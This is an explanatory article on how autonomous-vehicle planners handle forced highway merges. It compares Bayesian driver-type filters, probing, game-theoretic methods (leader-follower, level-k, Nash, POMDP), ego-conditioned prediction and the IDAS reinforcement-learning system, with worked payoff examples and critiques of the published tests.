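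The extra detail matters because a selfish driver can also open a gap. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, an earlier version of the same work by Li, Liu and colleagues, simulates a highway where every driver is egoistic. One driver moves to the inner lane to get more space in front, and the self-driving car accelerates past a second car to take the place left behind. In the same scene, an older planner that sorts drivers only into leaders and followers couldn't classify the driver who changed lanes. Its estimate stayed at 50–50, and the self-driving car slowed down and merged later, behind the second car. This single scene was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the finer categories help.

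### What the forced-merge tests show

In one simulation in the 2023 paper, the driver on the highway is altruistic, but the ego car starts without this information. For the first second, it slows down and tentatively starts to merge behind the other car. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the altruistic driver brakes to let it in, so both cars are slowing for each other. The filter's estimate then converges on "altruistic", and the ego car breaks off its first attempt, accelerates, and merges in front between 2.0 and 5.5 seconds.

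The filter identified this driver correctly, but the test was easy because the simulated driver followed the same behaviour model that the filter uses to interpret drivers. Real drivers don't exactly fit any of the 22 descriptions.

Recorded traffic is a harder test of prediction. Li and colleagues used the filter to track cars in drone recordings of German highways for a while and then forecast 6,774 of their paths. The average position error stayed below 4 m, less than a car's length, for forecasts of up to nine seconds. Tracking a car for longer reduced the largest errors.

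The researchers then tested merging on the three recordings that include a ramp, in which 75 vehicles merged. They replaced each of these vehicles with a simulated ego car that started from the same position and speed. It merged successfully all 75 times, usually faster than the human driver had. But the recorded cars couldn't react to it, because they followed the paths they had taken in 2018, when a different vehicle was on the ramp.

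In one of the published examples, a highway driver changes lanes to make room for a merging human driver, and the self-driving car sees the lane change and takes the space. The test doesn't show that the highway driver would have made room for the self-driving car. All three recordings also come from one stretch of road between 9:15 and 9:53 on a single morning.

The merges were so quick that they provide only limited evidence about whether the car can infer what other drivers will do. The planner allows four seconds for a lane change, and 64 of the 75 merges took less than five seconds in total. In those 64, the car had less than a second to watch other drivers before it started to move. Most of the merges probably succeeded because there was already enough room.

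The tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator, used traffic that does react. Li and colleagues ran 200 merges, 50 at each of four settings for how likely drivers were to yield. The self-driving car succeeded in all of them, even when no driver was willing to yield, though merges took longer on average when fewer drivers were. In the dense example they describe in detail, the traffic flow and density imply an average speed of about 24 km/h, which is closer to a traffic jam than to the 120 km/h of the ramp example. In slow traffic a car can wait beside a gap and try again, as the self-driving car did in that example when it aborted its first attempt after 4.6 seconds.

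### Speeding up to see what happens

A filter can distinguish driver types only by behaviour that differs between them. If the ego car stays in its lane and gives no sign of merging, yielding and non-yielding drivers both usually drive on. If each type slows with the same probability, say 0.05, then seeing a driver slow, even ten times, would leave a belief of 0.5 unchanged. The planner can get around this by probing, which means making a small move that the two types would respond to differently. The tentative merge in the altruistic-driver simulation worked partly in this way.

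Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, built a planner based on probing. It assigns each driver on the main road a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for drivers who care more about getting ahead than about comfort. The estimate starts at 0.5 because there is no information about the driver yet.

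The self-driving car speeds up, and its planner uses a game-theory calculation to predict whether the other driver will yield or accelerate. The planner then watches that driver's speed and changes its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness only if the prediction was wrong. If it predicted acceleration and the driver didn't speed up, the driver is less aggressive than estimated, so the planner lowers the upper limit of the range of possible values. If it predicted yielding and the driver sped up, it raises the lower limit. The new estimate is the middle of the new range. For example, suppose the range is 0 to 1, the estimate is 0.5, and the planner predicts acceleration, which holds only for drivers above 0.4. If the driver doesn't speed up, their aggressiveness must be below 0.4, so the estimate drops to 0.2.

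In the first of three simulated scenes, the ego car accelerated after about 2 seconds to test the driver beside the nearest gap. Half a second later, that driver sped up to close it. The planner revised its estimate and merged in front of a more patient driver further back. In the second scene, the driver beside the nearest gap was patient, and the ego car merged in front of them. In the third, every driver was aggressive, and the ego car kept slowing down until it merged. Slowing down is reasonable at 10 m/s, the speed of these simulated cars, but on a highway it would make the merge more dangerous.

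The researchers then ran 100 tests of the first scene and compared their planner with three others that also use game theory. Theirs had no collisions, and the others had 0, 1 and 6. The other planner with no collisions didn't probe, so the tests don't show that probing prevents crashes. The researchers' planner gave a smoother ride and a longer average time to collision (6.2 seconds, against 4.5 to 5.9 for the others), but probing wasn't the only difference between the planners. The simulated drivers were also easier to read than people, since patient and aggressive ones differed only in car-following settings such as the preferred time headway.

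A probe uses up some of the remaining lane. In the ramp example, accelerating at 1 m/s² for one second and waiting another half-second for a reaction takes almost 40 m of the 150 m available. That leaves about 4.3 seconds of lane for a lane change that takes three. A car on a ramp should be speeding up anyway, though, so it loses little by probing if the other driver lets it in. The harder problem may be that every merging car accelerates, so a highway driver might not realize that the car is testing whether they will yield.

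### Do people treat self-driving cars differently?

Drivers may respond differently to a self-driving car than to one driven by a person, although everything so far assumes they don't. This is partly because self-driving cars have had a distinctive way of driving. MIT News, reporting on the SVO work, described them as so conservative at four-way stops and other intersections that they frustrated other drivers and were hard to understand. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) points out that video studies of real traffic have also found self-driving cars failing to go when another driver had yielded to them. A driver who makes room for a car that doesn't take it may be less willing to make room next time.

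Broaddus and colleagues studied how people adapt to different kinds of self-driving car, at a four-way intersection with yield signs and not on a highway. Fifty people from New York City drove in a virtual-reality simulator and met three kinds. One always yielded, one never did, and one was contingent, meaning that it decided from the other driver's movements, using a neural network that had learned from encounters between human drivers. The published trial counts add up as follows:

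| Self-driving car | Person went first | Car went first | Share in which the person went first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always yields | 151 | 48 | 76% |
| Contingent | 116 | 84 | 58% |
| Never yields | 10 | 185 | 5% |

The study's main product is a set of response maps, formulas that use the recent positions of both cars to predict how hard a person will accelerate or brake. The maps differ between the three kinds of car. In one scenario, when the self-driving car went first, people braked as the yielding and contingent cars came close, but accelerated behind the car that never yields because it would soon be out of the way. In another, where neither car clearly had priority, people started to accelerate earlier with the yielding car than with the other two.

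So people do respond to how a self-driving car behaves, and they do so within a few seconds. But all three cars were self-driving, so the study can't show whether people would respond differently to a human driver who moved the same way.

The experiment also doesn't test whether drivers take advantage of cars that they know will yield. In the scenarios where the self-driving car had right of way, people went ahead of the yielding car in 72% of trials and of the contingent car in 45%, which hints that they might. But a driver who goes after the car has stopped to let them through isn't exploiting it. Exploitation would mean pushing in before the car has shown any sign of yielding, because the driver expects it to. Testing for that would require drivers who can recognize the car and have met it before, on a road where a misjudgement has consequences for them.

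If drivers did learn to do this on highways, the self-driving car would lose its place in the queue and its planner's estimates would become less accurate. Suppose most drivers who would slow for a human now wait for the self-driving car to give way first, so that a yielding driver slows with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. A single slowing should then raise the planner's belief that the driver is yielding from 0.5 to only 0.67. A planner that took its probabilities from merges between human drivers would still calculate 0.86.

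## How does a planner allow for the effect of its own move on other drivers?

Even when a driver will probably yield, the planner has to weigh what the ego car gains by merging if that estimate is right against what it loses if the estimate is wrong. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, sets out these gains and losses in a table of payoffs. Here the numbers are invented, and the first in each cell is the ego car's payoff and the second is the following driver's.

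| | Following driver yields | Following driver holds speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego car merges | 3, 1 | −20, −20 |
| Ego car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A crash scores -20 for both of them. If the ego car waits and the driver holds speed, the ego car can soon merge behind, which scores 1. If the ego car waits and the driver slows for it, both lose time without any benefit.

Let p be the probability that the driver yields. The average payoffs for the ego car are:

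merging: 3p − 20(1 − p) = 23p − 20

waiting: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

Merging has the higher expected payoff only when p is above 0.875. In the earlier two-type example, the planner's belief that the driver would yield rose to 0.86 after the driver slowed once and to 0.97 after the driver slowed again. With these payoffs, the ego car should wait after the first slowing and merge after the second.

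The threshold depends mostly on the cost of a crash. If a crash cost 100 instead of 20, p would have to exceed 0.971, and two observations of slowing would barely be enough. But merging in front of a driver who holds speed often ends in hard braking or an aborted lane change, and the lower cost of these outcomes reduces the threshold.

So far p is a fixed number, but the driver's best choice depends on what the ego car does. In the table, the driver does better to yield if the ego car merges (1 instead of −20) and to hold speed if it waits (3 instead of 0). Neither player has a move that is best whatever the other does, and Lin and Tian note that such moves are rare in traffic. A forecast that assumes the ego car stays in its lane will predict that the driver holds speed, so an interaction-aware planner makes a separate prediction for each move the ego car might make.

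### A leader and a follower

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Ford, built a planner for forced merges that allows for the effect of its own move on other drivers. They model each highway driver as either a leader, who intends to go first, or a follower, who intends to yield. A leader can be behind the self-driving car, because the roles describe intentions rather than positions.

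A follower doesn't know what the other car will do, so it chooses the move whose worst result is least bad. In the payoff table, the worst result is 0 for yielding and −20 for holding speed, so a driver in the follower role yields. A leader assumes that the other car is a follower, predicts its move and picks the best reply. A driver in the leader role therefore expects the ego car to wait, because a follower in its place could lose 20 by merging and would lose nothing by waiting. The driver's best reply is to hold speed, for a payoff of 3.

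This differs from the standard leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which the follower sees the leader's move before choosing its own. In that game, a driver who saw the self-driving car waiting would hold speed. In Liu and colleagues' version, the cautious follower yields even then, so both cars can end up hanging back.

The real planner compares many more than two moves. A highway car has 81 possible speed profiles, and the ego car has 162 possible paths, which differ in when it starts the lane change and whether and when it turns back. Together they make 13,122 combinations for a single highway car. The planner scores each combination on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and keeping a comfortable distance, giving less weight to later events. Because this takes too long to repeat while driving, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the choices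 of leaders and followers.

A merge then runs as a loop:

1. The planner predicts where each highway car should be if its driver is a leader and if its driver is a follower, and updates the probabilities of the two roles with a Bayesian filter. Each role starts at 0.5, and the planner assumes that drivers keep their role throughout the merge.
2. For each of the 162 paths, it predicts how each highway driver would respond in either role, and averages the scores using the current probabilities.
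3. It throws out paths that are too likely to lead to a collision or off the road, and picks the best of the rest.
4. The car carries out only the first step of that path, and the loop starts again with new measurements.

Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, because the planner always looks the same amount of time ahead. Liu and colleagues use four steps, which together must cover at least the 3 seconds a lane change takes. Looking further ahead can give better plans but takes longer to compute.

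The third step allows at most a 10% chance that a path is unsafe. Because the planner predicts a single response for each role, a path that is safe only if the driver yields becomes acceptable when the probability that the driver is a follower reaches 0.9. In the payoff example, 0.86 is too low and 0.97 is high enough. The planner adds the risks from different highway cars, so if two drivers each have a 6% chance of making a path unsafe, the total is 12% and the planner rejects the path.

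A 10% risk would be far too high if the decision were final, but the planner recalculates at every step and the car can still turn back. The limit covers only the risk that the planner has mistaken one role for the other, not the risk from a driver who fits neither role, such as one who hasn't noticed the merging car.

Leaving the road carries a large penalty, though a smaller one than a collision, so the ego car becomes more willing to merge in front of leaders as its lane runs out. In the model, leaders foresee this and slow down for their own safety. This lets the ego car force its way into a gap that nobody meant to offer, provided that real drivers also anticipate the merge.

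### How the leader-follower planner did

Liu and colleagues first tested the planner against simulated drivers who followed the two role rules exactly. When all three drivers were leaders, the ego car slowed after about a second and merged behind them. When all three were followers, it sped up and merged in front of them. When the first was a leader and the other two were followers, it merged behind the first.

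They then replaced these drivers with ones that used the Intelligent Driver Model. Drivers who meant to yield followed the ego car, and the rest followed the car in front of them. When all three kept only half a second behind the car in front, the planner classified them as leaders and the ego car merged last. When all three kept 1.5 seconds, it classified the second driver as a probable follower and the ego car merged ahead of that driver. The estimate was wrong because the driver did not intend to yield, but the merge was safe because the driver had left a lot of room.

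The third test used recordings of US Highway 101, made between 7:50 and 8:20 in the morning as congestion built up. The researchers took 198 merges and put the ego car in the place of the merging vehicle:

| Result | Merges |
| --- | --- |
| Merged safely | 193 (97.5%) |
| Ran out of lane | 4 |
| Collided | 1 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to traffic that left no safe margin, or to the planner never becoming confident enough about a driver's role. As in the German replay test, the recorded cars couldn't respond to the ego car, so the replays test whether the planner can recognize a driver who won't yield, but not whether a driver would give way to an assertive move. In one recording, the human and the planner both tried to pass a truck, then slowed and merged behind it.

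The planner took an average of 0.18 to 0.26 seconds per step in MATLAB on a desktop computer. A car doing 25 m/s travels up to 6.5 m in that time.

### How many steps ahead the driver thinks

Level-k reasoning replaces the two roles with a count of how many steps ahead a driver thinks. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores how other drivers will react. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0 and picks the best response. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level-1, and so on.

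If level-0 drivers just keep going, a level-1 driver on the highway in the payoff game expects the ego car to merge regardless, and so yields. A level-2 driver expects the ego car to reason like a level-1 driver and wait, and so holds speed. Here the level-2 driver is more aggressive than the level-1 driver, though a different level-0 rule could reverse this.

*Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) applies the idea to a forced merge, where the ego car has to change lanes within a marked stretch of road. The planner's reward is the distance the ego car covers plus ten times its sideways progress into the target lane. The ego car merges ahead of a level-1 driver and behind a level-2 driver.

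The ego car has to reason exactly one level above the other driver. If both are level-2, each expects the other to give way and both lose 20. If both are level-1, both hang back. The planner must also solve the problem for every lower level before it can predict a level-2 driver. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023) consider this a substantial computing burden in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*.

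### Choices that fit together

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither driver could gain by changing only their own choice. Neither driver has a fixed role. The planner assumes that the other driver also pursues their own payoff and reaches the same equilibrium.

The payoff table has two equilibria. In one, the ego car merges and the driver yields. In the other, the ego car waits and the driver holds speed. If the planner acts on the first and the driver on the second, the ego car merges while the driver holds speed, and both lose 20. When there are several equilibria, Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the highest total payoff, but here both total 4, so their rule results in a tie.

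Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, point out that identical software makes this worse, because two cars running the same program in mirror-image positions make the same choice and neither gives way. They cite reports of self-driving cars from one company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. Stackelberg games and level-k reasoning avoid the problem by assigning roles in advance, but this fails if both cars take the same role. Their method instead keeps every equilibrium open until the other car's movements show which one it is heading for. A ramp is less symmetrical than a narrow street, so two identical cars are less likely to get stuck there.

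There is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. The ego car merges and the driver holds speed one time in eight each, so both go in one encounter out of 64. *Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses solutions of this kind as forecasts. It models a ramp merge as a game in which each car yields or doesn't, and learns the payoff weights from recorded human driving. The method's decisions were about 82% similar to human ones across 188 recorded interactions, and about 73% similar in tests with a real vehicle. This suggests that a two-by-two game describes drivers fairly well, though a car that copies human decisions also copies some human mistakes.

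Zhang and colleagues use a larger game, in which the self-driving car chooses among three gaps and can stay in its lane, change lanes or move partway over to see how other drivers respond. The surrounding traffic, treated as one player, either yields or doesn't. The planner simulates five seconds of driving for each combination, then scores the results for safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the target lane. In the simulation, a highway driver responds to the merging car as if it were already in the lane but further ahead than it really is. The extra distance depends on how willing that driver is to yield.

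The researchers ran 500 simulations for each starting belief, randomly varying the ego car's starting position and speed. In every simulation, a Nash equilibrium existed, and the one they selected matched the solution of a Stackelberg game led by either the ego car or the traffic. The researchers therefore didn't have to specify who should lead in each situation, because the selected equilibrium determined it.

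Solving for an equilibrium can be fast when there are only two cars. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that took under 50 milliseconds with 160 possible strategies per car. The researchers tested it in a real Renault Zoé against a human driver, but at a test-track intersection rather than on a highway, and the Renault slowed to between 2 and 3.5 m/s. They expect the search to become much larger with more cars.

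### Planning to find out more

Liu and colleagues' planner updates its belief about the other driver's type at every step, but it chooses each path as if that belief will stay the same. A planner can instead use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden, here the driver's type. This planner needs the probability of each possible response by each type of driver to each move, but it doesn't have to assume that drivers reason well. It then calculates what it might observe next, how its belief would change, and what it would do in each case.

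In the payoff game, with a belief of 0.86, merging at once has an expected payoff of about −0.2, and giving up the gap has one of 0.14. A POMDP planner also considers watching the driver for another moment. With the probabilities from the earlier two-type example, the driver slows again with probability 0.53. The belief then rises to 0.97, and merging has an expected payoff of about 2.4. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.73, and the ego car waits, for an expected payoff of 0.27. Watching first therefore averages about 1.4, which makes it the best choice unless the delay lowers the payoff by more than about 1.2. On the example ramp, the following car gets more than 8 m closer with every second of delay.

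POMDP planning takes a lot of computation. If a planner considers ten moves and five possible observations at each step, there are more than 300 million possible sequences over five steps. Liu and colleagues say that POMDP planners therefore usually consider only one other vehicle at a time.

Researchers reduce the computation further by evaluating only a sample of the sequences. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) describes a planner that does this. In simulations with two cars in the target lane and a speed limit of 16 m/s (58 km/h), it merged successfully in 99.4% of attempts. However, the planner predicted the other cars' movements with the same car-following model that controlled them in the simulation.

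The methods compare roughly as follows. The times come from different computers and different problems, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Method | What it assumes about the other driver | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader-follower game | has one of two roles and keeps it | 0.18 to 0.26 s per step with up to three highway cars (Liu and colleagues) |
| Level-k reasoning | thinks a certain number of steps ahead | rises with each level, because the planner solves the lower ones first |
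| Nash equilibrium | pursues their own payoff and settles on the same equilibrium | under 0.05 s for two cars (Naidja and colleagues), rising quickly with more |
| POMDP | responds to each move with known probabilities, which depend on driver type | multiplies with every step of looking ahead |

### Planning around an effect on people

All these planners can go wrong by overestimating how much other drivers will do for them. The risk is easiest to see in an early planner that relied on its effect on people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that self-driving cars predicted where people would go and then tried to stay out of their way, which made the cars defensive and hard to understand. Their planner treats the human driver as somebody who also plans, with a reward function that the researchers estimate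 from examples of human driving. It works in two layers:

driver's response to a plan = whatever earns the driver the most, given that plan

ego car's choice = the plan that earns the ego car the most, given the driver's response to it

Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the interaction as an approximate Stackelberg game, in which the self-driving car chooses its move first and the human driver responds.

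The planner produced moves that the researchers hadn't programmed. The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to get them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. In a lane-change example on a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind the person when the planner treats them as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead and relies on them to brake when the planner predicts their response. Tests with human drivers suggested that the car could produce the reactions it planned for.

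In the payoff game, assuming that the other driver always picks the best reply is dangerous. If the ego car merges, the driver's payoff is 1 for yielding and −20 for holding speed. Under this assumption the driver will always yield, so the planner should always merge, whatever it believes about the driver. It would make the same decision even if it put the chance of yielding at 0.1.

In a later version, described in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car estimates each driver's style during the encounter and makes small probing moves to reveal it. The planner also assumes that people's choices are only approximately optimal. The usual formula for this is the exponential one that Li and colleagues apply to their driver categories.

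With the payoffs above, this barely helps, because the formula predicts that fewer than one driver in a billion would hold speed. Dividing all the payoffs by ten leaves the ranking of the outcomes unchanged but lowers the predicted chance of yielding to 0.89, just above the 0.875 threshold. The protection therefore depends on how strongly real drivers respond to payoffs, which has to be measured.

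### Ego-conditioned prediction

Many newer planners replace the reward-maximizing driver with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. An ego-conditioned prediction is a forecast of what another driver will do if the ego car makes a particular move. One way to train a network to make these predictions, described in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), is to include the future paths of some vehicles in its input. The network can then forecast how one driver's path would change if another vehicle took a different path.

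According to *INTERACT* (2026), ordinary prediction models have become very accurate but have brought only marginal benefits for planning in interactive traffic, partly because their forecasts don't depend on what the self-driving car intends to do.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, argue that ego-conditioned planners may become too aggressive because they treat the ego car as acting and other drivers as reacting, and so implicitly expect others to make way. Hu and colleagues' warning about planners that assume they know how other drivers will react points to the same risk.

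In the payoff game, suppose the planner predicts that 95% of drivers will yield to a merge. Merging is then worth 1.85 and waiting 0.05, so the planner merges. If only 80% actually yield, drivers hold speed four times as often as predicted. Merging is then worth −1.6 and waiting 0.2, so the planner has chosen the worse move.

Recorded traffic could produce this error. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, 800 highway drivers are willing to yield and 200 aren't. Human drivers on the ramp can often tell which is which, so they merge in front of 760 of the willing drivers and only 40 of the unwilling ones. In the recordings, 95% of the drivers they merged in front of were willing to yield. A planner that learned this figure but merged without telling the two groups apart would meet an unwilling driver 20% of the time.

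Models that predict traffic step by step, including the one Mustafa and colleagues use, probably suffer less from this problem. At each step, the simulated driver responds only to what the ego car has already done, not to the rest of its plan. But these models still learn from human merges, and humans rarely merge in front of a driver who clearly won't yield.

There is some evidence that leading carries a risk. Zhang and colleagues compared their Nash planner with one that always made the ego car the Stackelberg leader, and with EPSILON, an existing planner that simulates several possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest cost. They ran 200 merges at each of two speeds in the CARLA simulator, on a 100 m stretch of lane, among mostly selfish drivers who did react:

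| Planner | Collisions at about 5 m/s | Collisions at about 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 1% | 5% |
| Ego car always leads | 6% | 11% |
| EPSILON | 2% | 30% |

At the higher speed, all three planners took about 6.9 seconds to merge, so leading didn't save time. EPSILON did much worse than the planner that always led, so over-trust isn't the only cause of crashes. A 5% crash rate at 36 km/h still means one crash in every 20 merges.

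### Keeping several responses in view

Mustafa and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of ego-conditioned prediction without the overconfidence. Their planner samples many sequences of steering and acceleration around its previous plan and groups similar ones together. For one representative of each group, it generates several possible responses from the other drivers, each with a probability. For a given plan, a driver might yield in most of the simulated futures and hold speed in the rest.

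The planner converts these futures into a collision probability at each moment and adds a penalty that grows with the risk, plus a large extra penalty above a set threshold. It then averages the sampled sequences, giving much more weight to those with lower total penalties. For example, three sequences with penalties of 2, 3 and 5 could get weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%. The method is called model predictive path integral control after this averaging. The car carries out the first step of the averaged sequence, and the planner starts again.

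The method also favours moves that test how another driver will respond. If the ego car hangs back, the other driver yields in some simulated futures and holds speed in others, so the estimated collision risk of merging later stays high. Edging over shifts the probabilities towards one response. The lower uncertainty reduces the estimated risk, so the planner needs no separate reward for gathering information.

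The researchers tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator, with drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. For comparison, they built four simpler planners from the same prediction model and the same sampling method. In the on-ramp test, each planner had 20 runs:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time to merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full planner | 0 of 20 | 8.3 s |
| Predicts other drivers first, then plans | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11.5 s |
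| Predictions depend only on its previous plan | 5 of 20 (25%) | 7.8 s |
| Considers only the most likely response | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7.5 s |
| Considers several responses but keeps their probabilities fixed | 3 of 20 (15%) | 9.1 s |

The three simpler ego-conditioned planners merged faster than the one that ignored its effect on other drivers, but they also crashed more often, as the critique predicts. In one run with a driver who didn't yield, two of the three planned for the driver to make way and collided, while the full planner delayed its merge.

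Twenty runs are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. A planner that crashed in 14% of merges would still complete 20 without a collision about one time in 20. If all the runs were independent, a difference as large as 0 crashes against 5 would arise by chance about one time in 20, and 0 against 3 about one time in four. Mustafa and colleagues also built all the competing planners themselves, which isolates the effect of each design choice but doesn't show how the full planner compares with other teams' systems.

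In a separate test, the ego car had to merge into an occupied lane beside it. The full planner merged in 75% of runs and the others in 37.5% to 62.5%. The paper gives 20 runs for this test too, but that can't be right, since 37.5% of 20 is seven and a half merges. The percentages fit 16 runs. If that is the true number, the full planner merged 12 times, two more than the next best planner, and the worst merged 6 times.

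The cars also moved very slowly, averaging 1.5 to 2.5 m/s in the on-ramp test and about 3.5 m/s in the adjacent-lane test, between walking and slow cycling speed. A car moving at 2.5 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in less than a metre, so it can start to move over and still stop if the other driver doesn't yield. At 25 m/s, the same braking takes 78 m, more than half of the 150 m left on the example ramp.

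## Can a car learn when to yield and when to go first?

Game-theory planners work out the other driver's response while the car is moving, which requires computing time and a model of that driver. Reinforcement learning does most of its computing in advance. A neural network controls a car through many simulated merges, its moves earn rewards or penalties, and training makes the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. On the road, the network only has to turn the latest measurements into a move.

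Training a car to merge requires other cars, so engineers need a model of how other drivers behave. Hu and colleagues point out that such a model is usually unavailable, so they trained all the cars at once with one shared network, and the cars served as each other's traffic. Their 2019 system is called IDAS, for "interaction-aware decision making with adaptive strategies". Researchers have since trained much larger networks on thousands of times more driving, but IDAS is small enough to explain in full, and later systems reuse many of its parts.

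### Inputs, moves and masks

The IDAS network has five inputs:

- the car's road priority, which is 1 on the main road and 0 on the merging road (roads of equal standing get the same number)
- its driver type, from −2 (less cooperative) to 2 (very cooperative)
- its own speed, acceleration and distance to the merge point
- a map of its own lane, 100 m ahead and 100 m behind
- the same kind of map for the other lane

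Each map divides the lane into half-metre cells. For each cell, it records whether a vehicle is there and how fast that vehicle is moving relative to the car.

Each car gets a random driver type at the start, which affects how it drives but is hidden from the other cars. One network can therefore produce both patient and pushy drivers, and each car learns among the whole range. The network has no memory, so it can't build up an estimate of another driver's type over several seconds as a Bayesian filter does. It can only respond to what is visible now, such as a lower relative speed after the other driver has slowed.

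The network picks one of seven actions five times a second. Five change the acceleration by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m/s². The sixth brakes hard at 4 m/s², and the seventh releases the brake. The car therefore needs ten decisions, or two seconds, to go from a steady speed to an acceleration of 2 m/s², which gives the other cars time to respond.

Before the network picks a move, three masks remove those that are clearly wrong. One keeps acceleration and its rate of change within normal limits. Another enforces the speed limit, though a merging car may exceed it in the last 100 m. The third uses the Intelligent Driver Model to keep a safe distance from the car in front. The masks save training time because the network doesn't have to learn from crashes not to follow too closely. But it mostly has to learn how to avoid a car on the other road.

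### The rewards

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Getting through the merge safely | (15 × driver type + 50) ÷ 4, which is 5 for type −2 and 20 for type 2 |
| Collision | −5 × priority − 5, which is −10 for priority 1 and −5 for priority 0 |
| Making another car brake hard | −5 |
| Any sudden braking within 50 m of the merge point | −1, counted only in the reward for the whole group |

Two of these formulas don't match their explanations. Hu and colleagues write that if a merging car and a main-road car collide, the merging car should bear more of the responsibility because the other has right of way. But the printed formula penalizes the main-road car more, 10 against 5. This may be a misprint. If the cars did train with these numbers, those with right of way had more reason to be careful than the merging cars.

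Hu and colleagues say that a small finishing reward makes a car hurry because training discounts later rewards, but discounting alone doesn't explain why the reward's size would matter. Their discount factor is 0.9. If it applies at every decision, a reward that comes one second, or five decisions, later is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, times as much. The reduction is proportionally the same for a reward of 5 and a reward of 20.

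The size does matter when there is a fixed penalty to weigh it against, and then it works in the opposite direction. Suppose a merging car can go first, with a 25% chance of a collision, or wait and finish safely one second later. (The 25% is invented.)

| Driver type | Finishing reward | Value of going first | Value of waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2, less cooperative | 5 | 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.59 × 5 = 2.95 | wait |
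| 2, very cooperative | 20 | 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 5 = 13.75 | 0.59 × 20 = 11.8 | go first |

With the reward formulas as printed, the cooperative driver takes the risk and the uncooperative one waits. But in the published test, the merging car took longer on average the more cooperative it was (from type −2 to type 2), as Hu and colleagues intended. Something other than their explanation must have produced that result, and the formulas don't show what.

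### Two stages and two critics

IDAS trains in two stages. For the first 20,000 episodes, one learner drives among robot cars that follow the rules strictly. They never yield to a merging car, and when they merge, they always give way to cars on the main road. The learner has to follow the same rules or it crashes. For the next 50,000 episodes, eight learners, all starting with the network from the first stage, share the road without robot cars. Only in this second stage can a car learn that others may make room for it.

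During training, a second network called a critic estimates how much reward is still to come. When a move turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that move more likely. IDAS has two critics. The first has the same information as the driver and predicts that driver's own reward. The second has full information about every car and predicts the whole group's reward.

A group reward doesn't show whose move earned it, so the second critic compares the predicted reward for the move a car made with the average for all the moves it could have made, keeping everyone else's moves the same. Suppose the critic predicts a group reward of 30 if the merging car brakes, 20 if it holds its speed and 10 if it accelerates, and the network currently chooses these with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 19. Braking scores 11 above it, so training makes braking more likely, and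 accelerating scores 9 below it. In the combined training signal, the individual critic counts for 70% and the group critic for 30%. Neither critic is needed after training.

### Testing IDAS

Hu and colleagues generated 100 random scenarios, chose one car in each as the ego car, and ran five planners in its place:

| Planner | Success | "Perfect" success | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
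| IDAS | 100% | 95% | 17.51 m/s |
| IDAS, first training stage only | 93% | 64% | 13.76 m/s |
| IDAS, trained in a single stage | 77% | 23% | 15.44 m/s |
| State machine with car-following | 94% | 57% | 14.45 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model alone | 80% | 12% | 17.01 m/s |

A "perfect" success is a run in which every car gets through without losing any reward. Both training stages helped. With only the first stage, merging cars always yielded to traffic on the main road and held up the cars behind them. A network that had to learn everything at once, in a single stage of 70,000 episodes, did worse than the state machine.

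The comparison with fixed rules is less convincing. The surrounding cars all ran IDAS's own policy, with varying driver types, so IDAS, unlike the fixed rules, drove among the partners it had trained with. The Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the car in front in its own lane, yet it got through 80 times out of 100, probably in part because the cars on the other road made way for it. It would probably have done worse among drivers who hold their speed, and IDAS might have too.

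The "perfect" score is also based on the reward that IDAS was trained to maximize, which the fixed rules couldn't take into account. The average speeds cover only the perfect runs, 95 for IDAS and 12 for the Intelligent Driver Model. Even 100 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%.

The merge point was fixed, too. Each car followed a set path and chose only its acceleration, on roads 250 m long with speed limits of 15 or 20 m/s (54 or 72 km/h). This setup excludes highway entrances, which Hu and colleagues leave for future work. They also say that a learned policy can't fully guarantee safety in the real world.

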